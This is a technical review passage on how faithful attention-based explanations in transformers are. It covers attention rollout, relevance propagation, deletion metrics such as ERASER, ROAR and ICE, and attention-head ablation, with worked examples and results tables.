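### Attention rollout

The vectors in a transformer's upper layers mix information from many tokens, as a BiLSTM's hidden states do. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer, it averages the weights over heads into a matrix W, with one row per receiving position. It then adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward, and halves the sum so that each row still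 adds up to 1:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout. In the following example with two tokens and two layers, each pair of numbers gives the shares of the first and second token.

| Position | Layer 1, W | Layer 1, A | Layer 2, W | Layer 2, A | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.76, 0.24 |
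| Second | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.48, 0.52 |

Information from the first token can reach the second position by two routes. It can come from the first position in layer 2, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or it can arrive in layer 1 and stay there through layer 2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The total is 0.48, so the rollout gives the second token slightly more weight than the first, whereas the last layer's raw weights are 0.8 for the first token and 0.2 for the second.

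Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect. Rollout had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with these effects, far above the 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention but only slightly above the 0.69 for the first layer's. On DistilBERT, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. A related method in the paper, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each token. It did about as well as rollout on both models.

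Rollout assumes that the residual connection and attention each supply half of every vector, and it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward parts. It also ignores the output, so it gives the same scores whichever class the model favours (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention could pass information on, not as the exact course of the hidden states.

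Attention sinks make rollout's problems worse. If every position in the 32 layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the first token the average weight of 0.708, the share left for all other tokens would be multiplied by 0.646 at each layer, and rollout would assign them less than a millionth in total. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout would favour early tokens in generative models and would need a correction. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative model that reads images and found artefacts at the last two image patches instead, perhaps because positions can't attend to later ones. Rollout's scores matched the annotated objects much less well than those of the paper's own method.

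### Gradient weighting and relevance propagation

One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient before combining the layers, so that the result depends on the predicted class. *GMAR* (2025) applies a version of this to image classifiers, using gradients to weight each head in the rollout. Another remedy, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same at every layer.

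Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on their two transformers. The first column gives the average loss of confidence after removing the top-scored parts of the input, and the second gives the average loss after keeping only those parts. A good scoring method has a high number in the first column and a low one in the second.

| Score | Top parts removed | Only top parts kept | Rank correlation with effects |
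|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.136 | 0.150 | 0.360 |
| Rollout | 0.073 | 0.190 | 0.105 |
| LRP × gradient, all layers | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.299 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.318 | 0.093 | 0.434 |

Rollout did worse than the last layer's raw attention in all three columns, and in the second it was no better than random scores, so combining layers doesn't help by itself. The gradient-weighted version did best in all three columns. It also had the lowest violation rate of all the methods for transformers, though this was still 21.2% of inputs.

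LRP assigns parts of the actual output to the tokens, but its scores often don't resemble leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* examines this mismatch and proposes two possible causes.

The first is the rule for products. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and a recent variant called AttnLRP splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to x₁x₂, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they get 12, 6 and 6. The scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same and setting any one input to zero lowers y by 24 either way. The researchers confirmed this in two small networks that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for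 the two networks correlated at only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were close to zero (0.07 and −0.07).

The second suspected cause is the softmax. If all match scores are equal, the softmax still produces uniform weights, and the rule can spread relevance over tokens that supplied nothing. The rule also relies on a linear approximation, which may fail for a change as large as removing a token. An older variant, CP-LRP, avoids this step by treating the attention weights as fixed and passing relevance only through the value vectors. The next table compares the methods on BERT. The deletion gap measures how much better the prediction holds up when words are removed from least to most relevant than in the opposite order.

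| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods barely differed. The comparison can't isolate the softmax as the cause, because CP-LRP also avoids dividing relevance between weights and values, which is part of the first suspected cause. The evidence for that first cause comes from networks without a softmax, where the multiplications can be done in any order. In BERT, the softmax comes between the two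 products and fixes their order.

Both LRP variants had larger deletion gaps than leave-one-out, about twice as large on IMDB. This is probably because leave-one-out underrates words that can stand in for one another, and a long film review has many of these. A method can therefore agree poorly with leave-one-out and still predict well the effect of deleting many words together.

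## Deleting or keeping the most attended tokens

An attention heatmap usually highlights several words, and readers take them together as the explanation. To test this, researchers delete all the highlighted words at once, or delete everything else, and run the whole model again. Unlike deleting words one at a time, this can reveal the effect of words that can substitute for each other. But as more words are deleted, the text looks less like the model's training data, so it becomes harder to say why the output changed.

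### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language tasks in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two scores for such tests. Let x be the full text, r the highlighted tokens, and m the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

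sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means deleting the highlighted tokens makes the model less confident. Low sufficiency means the model stays confident when given only those tokens. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Either score is negative if the change makes the model more confident.

Suppose the three-token example, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 1, 1.5 and −3, has a final step that turns the weighted average o into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−o)). The probability for the full text is then 0.68. The model recomputes its weights after each deletion.

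| Highlighted tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| First and second | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| One random token, on average | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Deleting the most attended token hardly changes the prediction, but deleting the two most attended reverses it. The most attended token does better than a random one on both scores, but it isn't the best choice for sufficiency, because keeping only the second token would give a score of −0.14.

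The scores depend on how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either using the average number of tokens that people marked, or removing ever more tokens and averaging over the resulting curve. For the second option they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. With r_k for the tokens removed at step k, and nothing removed at step 0, the average is

(1/6) × Σ_k [m(x) − m(x without r_k)], for k from 0 to 5

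They average sufficiency in the same way.

### Attention on the ERASER tasks

DeYoung and colleagues tested attention in a classifier that passes text through BERT and then a BiLSTM with a single attention layer. The table gives curve averages for five tasks: film reviews, checking claims against a text (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC), common-sense questions (CoS-E), and inference (e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the decisive words). The random scores are averages of ten runs.

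| Task | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

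Attention clearly beat random scores only on film reviews. On the other four tasks, its comprehensiveness was just 0.003 to 0.024 higher than that of random scores. On e-SNLI, keeping the most attended words preserved the prediction less well than keeping random ones. LIME did much better, but the test favours it because LIME itself relies on masking words.

Attention did better at matching human judgement. On five of the seven tasks, it agreed with the evidence people had marked more closely than gradients, LIME or random scores did. A benchmark that used only human labels would therefore have ranked attention highly, which is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

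### Strange inputs

Confidence may fall after a deletion because the model has lost evidence or because the remaining text is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be with images. They replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on complete photographs dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the first classifier could not use it in that form.

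In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the tokens clearly causes the drop. But the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input depends partly on its random starting parameters and on settings its developers chose, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

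Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking any word leaves the same input, a lone mask token. If that input never appeared in training, the model had no data on how to classify it. Yet each word's importance is the model's score for that word minus its score for the lone mask token.

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules:

- cutting the tokens out, which shortens the text
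- putting a mask token in their place
- setting their input vectors to zero
- blocking all attention to them
- averaging the model's predictions over substitutes that another language model proposes.

They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and used the drop in accuracy to measure how unusual the resulting input was for the model. Masking tokens and blocking attention to them lowered accuracy least. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, zeroing the token vectors lowered a BERT model's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking did. Cutting tokens out lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a similar model, by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. The proposed substitutes often lowered accuracy most, by a margin of more than 10 points, although they should give the most natural text. Accuracy therefore seems an imperfect measure of how unusual the input is, because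 a natural substitute such as "dull" for "great" can lower accuracy by adding evidence for the other class.

The proposed remedies change different parts of the test, so they also answer different questions.

| Remedy | Question |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model on texts without the highlighted tokens | Do these tokens hold information that a new model needs for the task? |
| Retrain, rank the tokens again and repeat | Does the answer change once the tokens that could stand in for them are gone too? |
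| Train the model to handle gaps before testing it | Which tokens matter to a model that has learned what a gap means? |
| Fill the gaps with other text | Which tokens matter to the unchanged model when the text keeps its length? |
| Compare with random tokens | Do the highlighted tokens matter more than the same number of others? |

### Retraining on erased data

Hooker and colleagues proposed the first remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For every item in the training and test sets, they ranked the inputs by an importance score, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an uninformative value, and trained five models from scratch on the result. If the score is good, removing the top-ranked inputs should reduce accuracy faster than removing inputs at random. Most of the gradient-based methods they tested on image classifiers, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random.

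They illustrated the need for retraining with artificial data. Each example has 16 features,

x_i = a_i z / 10 + d_i η + ε_i / 10

and the task is to say whether z is positive. Only four features contain z, since a_i is zero for the rest. The noise η affects all 16, while ε_i is separate noise for each. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that lack z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

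The formula suggests another interpretation. The 12 features contain the noise η, so the trained model can use them to estimate it and subtract it from the four informative features. Removing the 12 would then disable this correction, and the model would fail because it relied on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features alone. If this interpretation is correct, both tests are right, because the first model used features that the task doesn't require. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that supplied the importance scores, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

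*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text and applied it to attention. In its example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a first round masks "great". If the next round uses the original ranking, it may mask "movie" and leave "liked", so the retrained model can still classify the review as favourable. The paper's version, Recursive ROAR, therefore recomputes the importance scores with each retrained model. On the diabetes summaries, only this version showed that the gradient scores were better than random.

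They tested the BiLSTM on eight of Jain and Wallace's datasets, masking another 10% of tokens in each round. They summarised each result by taking the area between the performance curves for random masking and for masking by importance score. They then divided this by the area that would result if performance dropped immediately to its level for fully masked texts.

No method was consistently best. Whether attention, gradients or Integrated Gradients did better than random depended on the dataset and the model. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. Attention concentrated its scores on fewer words than the other methods, which they consider an advantage when methods are equally faithful, because people understand shorter explanations more easily. They left attention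 out for RoBERTa because a transformer has no single attention score.

A good ROAR score may not reflect information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) modified importance maps for images using operations, such as blurring, that used neither the model nor the data. These operations can't add information about how the model decides, but they often improved the ROAR score. Blurring may help because it causes whole patches to be removed, so neighbouring pixels can't make up for the missing ones. The experiments covered only images, and the effect may be weaker in text, where neighbouring words are less alike than neighbouring pixels.

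### Training a model to accept gaps

Researchers can avoid retraining the model for every importance score by training it in advance on texts with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. These models lost 0.7 points of accuracy on complete texts, averaged over six datasets, but were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens. The differences between rules for replacing removed tokens almost disappeared.

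Training with gaps also changed the explanation scores. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried up to about 1,000 random sets of tokens and kept the one with the best score. On SNLI, the best sets for ordinary models had an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points, so the models were slightly more confident with at most half the words than with the whole text. After training with gaps, average sufficiency was 15.4 points. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness they found dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 points.

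Many of the high scores in ordinary models therefore came from token sets that happened to raise the model's confidence when its predictions were unreliable. The random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Evidently, a method can do well on these metrics by searching directly for token sets that score well.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines such training with the recursive procedure. It fine-tunes a model on masked texts, then masks the most important tokens in steps, recomputing the scores each time. The model needs no further retraining, and a statistical test checks whether each masked text still resembles the training data. Madsen and colleagues later moved the masking from fine-tuning to pretraining for the Guide Labs model.

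*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes with altered inputs, and it tests its evaluation method by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method's scores, so that the correct order of the versions is known. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier evaluation methods did. This is useful evidence, but recognising added noise may be easier than comparing attention with gradients, since both can be wrong in different ways without being noisy.

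A developer who plans to publish attention heatmaps can train the model on inputs with missing tokens from the start. This doesn't work for auditing a finished model, because the auditor would have to fine-tune it and the results would describe the fine-tuned version instead of the original.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

Another attempt to make the test gentler removes tokens by chance instead of taking the top few. Each token has an importance score s_i between 0 and 1. The Soft-NS score, a version of sufficiency, keeps each token with probability s_i and sets its input vector to zero otherwise. Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, removes each token with probability s_i. Both use the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical output distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. With H_0 as the distance between the original output and the output when all input vectors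 are zero,

Soft-NS = max(0, H_0 − H_keep) / H_0

Soft-NC = H_remove / H_0

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that this favors methods whose scores are high overall. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps one token on average and the second keeps 2.4. The second will usually preserve the output better just because it keeps more of the text.

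The next table shows the effect for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, a method Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, combines attention-like weights with gradients.

| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
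| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores ranked second of the eight methods on Soft-NS, ahead of attention and every standard gradient method. Across the eight methods, the number of words kept had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with Soft-NS. The case against Soft-NC is weaker than Huang and Chan suggest, because random scores removed far more words than Integrated Gradients but had the same Soft-NC.

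Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the mean equals a target π:

(1/n) × (s_1^α + … + s_n^α) = π

For a target of 0.5, the first method in the example needs an α of about 0.58, which turns its scores into 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26. The second needs an α of about 3.3, which turns its scores into 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. Both now keep 1.5 tokens on average, and their results should be nearly the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

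After the correction, attention beat random scores on the keeping test in all ten combinations of two models and five datasets, and on the removal test in seven of them. No method dominated the keeping test. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the removal test. The methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, so none of them reliably picked out a small set of words sufficient for the output. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods order the top words badly or the models need more context. They also concede that a text with zeroed vectors is still unlike natural text.

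A second version of the test holds the attention weights at their original values while the input changes, so it measures the effect of the tokens' content alone. In the standard version, the model also redistributes its attention over the remaining tokens.

### ICE: random sets and two replacement rules

Comparing highlighted tokens with random sets of exactly the same size removes the problem of unequal numbers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, do this separately for each text and repeat the comparison with two replacement rules. They keep the top-scored 20% of tokens, r, and intervene on all the others. Their measure is normalised score retention:

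NSR(r) = (s(x_r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s(x) is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, s(x_r) is its score after the intervention, and s(∅) is its score for an empty text. An NSR of 1 means the highlighted tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. NSR is a rescaled form of sufficiency, equal to 1 minus the sufficiency score divided by s(x) − s(∅).

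The test has four steps.

1. Compute the NSR of the highlighted tokens.
2. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and compute the NSR of each.
3. Take the share of random sets that the highlighted tokens beat. This is the win rate.
4. Calculate a p-value as (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51.

All sets for a text share the same s(x) and s(∅), so the normalisation does not affect the win rate as long as the full text scores higher than the empty one. Basu and Chakraborty call an average win rate above 60% faithful, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, 50% to 55% near random, and anything lower anti-faithful.

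The first replacement rule deletes the other tokens. The second, retrieval infill, puts tokens from other texts in their place, leaving out words known to indicate a class. In the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the positive class 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one.

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting text | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
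| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Basu and Chakraborty label the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful. By their thresholds, 68% also counts as faithful, so the rule changes the strength of the evidence here but not the classification. Even 92% is modest evidence for a single text, with a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. The phrase is also too short for a realistic test. Its five words form only ten pairs, so the 50 random sets must repeat many of them.

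Infill preserves the length of the text and uses familiar words, but it produces phrases like "Gorgeous a seductive an", where the word order is as strange as when tokens are deleted. Basu and Chakraborty accept that any intervention creates inputs the model was not trained on, and they use two rules because each distorts the text differently.

ICE tests the model as people actually use it, whereas F-Fidelity, according to the ICE paper, shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs. ICE also takes minutes per configuration instead of hours of fine-tuning. However, every ICE result still includes the effect of giving the model unfamiliar inputs.

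### What ICE found for attention

The main study covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News (sorting news into four topics). Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts per task and averaged attention over all heads and layers. The table gives average win rates in percent, with deletion first and infill second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
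|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
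| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention exceeded 60% under both rules in 11 of the 28 cases, nearly all of them on IMDB or e-SNLI. In those 11 cases, there is good evidence that the most attended fifth of the tokens preserves the prediction better than a random fifth.

Changing the replacement rule moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of the 28 cases. The largest of these changes was for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where deletion gave 86.4% and infill 42.6%, a gap of 44 points. The median gap across all 28 cases was about 3 points, and 24 were below 10. The paper's confidence intervals extend 2 to 5.5 points to either side, so a crossing like LFM2's on AG News, from 57.0% to 51.1%, could be partly chance.

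On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate than infill in 14 of 21 cases. On the long IMDB reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for 4 of the 7 models, by more than 20 points for the two Llamas. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it badly, while infill keeps its length. But deletion still gave the higher win rate for the other three models, so the reversal is only a tendency.

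They also report that explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 deletion cases. Gradient scores account for 14 of these and attention for only 4, two of which (47.5% and 49.4%) are close to 50%. The highest gradient score was often for a function word at the start of the sentence. In the phrase about the gorgeous, witty, seductive movie, it was for "a", which did worse than every random set. With infill, attention fell below 50% in 7 of its 28 cases.

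Comparing with random sets removes an effect of unnatural input only if all sets share it. In a small trial with GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 texts, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but only about 13% when a special token replaced the other words. If the special tokens had harmed all sets equally, the win rate would have stayed near 50%. Basu and Chakraborty don't use special-token replacement for generative models because it produces degenerate outputs. That is sensible, but it means the amount of disagreement between replacement rules depends on which rules a researcher considers reasonable.

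Attention's win rate also depended on the wording of the instruction and the share of tokens kept. Rewording the instruction to GPT-2 on SST-2 moved the win rate between 43.4% and 72.7%. That range is wider than the gap between replacement rules in all but one of the main cases. The main study keeps the top 20% of tokens, but on German texts, attention's win rate for GPT-2 rose from 47.2% with the top 10% to 66.6% with the top half. For French texts, the paper reports GPT-2 win rates of 15.8% in one table and 49.0% in another, both for the top 20%, so its non-English figures need independent confirmation.

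A high win rate also doesn't mean the model does the task well. On e-SNLI, GPT-2 chose the right one of three answers only 31% to 34% of the time, about as often as guessing would, yet its attention had a win rate of 64%.

The average advantage over random sets is rarely firm evidence about a particular text. In a separate experiment with BERT and 100 random sets per text, attention did significantly better than random for 33% of IMDB reviews and for none of the texts in four other datasets. The zeros are partly due to the method, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the paper's correction for testing 500 texts at once, no text can count as significant unless at least 50 do.

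### Human rationales and ERASER verdicts

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that people would find acceptable did better on their test. For three models on e-SNLI, they measured the overlap between the top 20% of tokens and the words that people had marked as decisive. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was close to zero for attention (0.016, 0.033 and 0.016) and for gradients. With 351 to 493 texts per model, the study could have missed a correlation below about 0.14. Each text's win rate was also noisy because it was based on 50 random sets, which would weaken any correlation. Still, on this task, overlap with the words people marked did not help predict whether the top tokens preserved the model's output.

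Finally, they compared their verdicts with those from ERASER's scores in 120 configurations. This comparison used reasoning steps instead of attention heatmaps, so it tests the scoring method and not attention. They counted an ERASER score above 0.5 as positive, and did the same for a win rate above 55%. The two methods disagreed in 53 configurations, and in 49 of those only ERASER's verdict was positive. For example, removing the chosen steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.96 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AG News, but the win rate was 36%, so removing random steps usually did at least as much damage.

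Basu and Chakraborty chose the threshold of 0.5 themselves. DeYoung and colleagues had already published random baselines next to their scores, and using those baselines would have avoided many of the false positives. ICE adds a comparison for each text, with sets of matching size and a measure of chance.

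## Ablating attention heads and redirecting attention

Deleting words changes the input to the whole model, so the result can't be traced to any one attention head. To test a single head, researchers leave the text unchanged and remove the head's output, a method called ablation. They can also keep the head and disrupt only where it attends, or direct attention towards words they expect to be useful.

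### How a head's output enters the model

Researchers call the matrix that combines the heads of a layer the output projection. Each head's weighted average meets only its own rows of that matrix. For H heads with averages z_1 to z_H and row blocks W_1 to W_H, the layer therefore adds

z_1 W_1 + … + z_H W_H

to the residual stream, the vector that each position carries from layer to layer. Ablating head h means removing the term z_h W_h, which a programmer can do by setting z_h to zero before the projection.

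Suppose a layer has two heads with averages 2 and 1 and rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer adds (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). Without the first head, it would add (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the finished output instead gives (0, 1) and removes half of each head's contribution.

### Huang's controls on GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the main task, copying, the model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should predict the fourth. In the second task, it should complete sums of two numbers up to 20. Huang used 200 examples of each task, and chose heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Huang measured the fall in the log-probability of the right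 answer, in nats. A fall of 0.1 nats lowers the probability by about 10%.

Across the 144 heads, the effects of zeroing after the projection correlated at only 0.057 with the effects of zeroing before it. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap. The two methods' results for a head differed by 0.067 nats on average. This is one sixth of the effect of the most important heads, though Huang calls the two comparable. It is still larger than the effect of a typical head, so a ranking from the faulty program gives almost no information about the heads. Huang examined only one such program, so it's unclear how common the mistake is.

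Accuracy was a poor measure of an ablation's effect in both tasks. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but an ablation can make the right word much less probable while leaving it the model's first choice. Log-probability can still change in both cases.

Huang then compared the five heads chosen by the correct method against 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers.

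| Average effect of removing one head, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, new copying examples | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

Removing one of the selected heads from GPT-2 small lowered the probability of the right word by about a third, compared with 3% for a random head. All of the control sets had much smaller effects. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (Spearman correlation 0.974).

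These heads affected copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139 nats, but the difference was at least as large for 7.8% of random sets of heads (p = 0.078). Huang had committed to reporting one larger run, with 500 examples per task, whatever the result. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads had a clearly larger effect on copying (p = 0.001).

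Judging by the first run's figures, removing the selected heads lowered GPT-2 small's average log-probability by about 0.27 nats on sums it couldn't do anyway. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, whose output every later layer uses, so removing them may disturb the processing of almost any text. The comparison between tasks is rough, because average log-probability started at −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, and a loss of 0.1 nats may not mean the same in both. Huang claims only that the selected heads have a larger effect than the controls, not that they carry out the copying.

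### Zero, average or borrowed activations

Huang replaced each head's output with zeros, a state that never occurred in training, and didn't try the two common alternatives. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, which Kadem and Zheng note makes an unusual activation less likely. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text.

Zeroing, mean ablation and resampling remove different things. If a head adds the same vector to every text, mean ablation changes nothing, but zeroing removes a constant that later layers may rely on. Resampling replaces information about the current text with information about another, so its effect depends on which other text is used. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over 15 replacement texts in *The Hydra Effect*.

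Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They worked with pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false. Let a be a component's activation on the statement being tested, a′ its activation on the other statement, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

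A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the activation of the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing the 3 with a dataset average of 2.2 is a dose of 0.2, so a little of the signal survives. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, which makes the component signal "false" more strongly than a false statement would, rather than silencing it. The dose also varies from pair to pair, and with all three methods it is determined by the data, not the researcher.

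### Changing only where a head attends

Ablating a head's output removes both its attention pattern and the values it passes on. A heatmap shows only the pattern, so a more direct test keeps the value vectors and output projection and changes only the attention weights. The simplest method, used in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), replaces a head's weights with uniform ones, so that each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position. The head still passes on information about the text but no longer selects which parts. Attention knockout, by comparison, blocks attention only between chosen positions.

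Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, disturbed the attention pattern through the query and key matrices. They studied how models separate the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People rated how related two uses of a word are, and R² measured the share of variation in those ratings that the distance between the model's vectors for the word could account for. The models were from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

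In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, as R² rose, two heads in layer 3 attended more from the ambiguous word to the word before it. By the end of training, one of them put 76% of its attention from the ambiguous word on the preceding word. Rivière and Trott set these heads' query and key matrices to zero, so the tokens' content could no longer affect the match scores. Without bias terms, every score would be zero and the weights would be uniform. In a second version, they reset the matrices to their values at the first training step. As a control, they did the same to two other heads in the layer.

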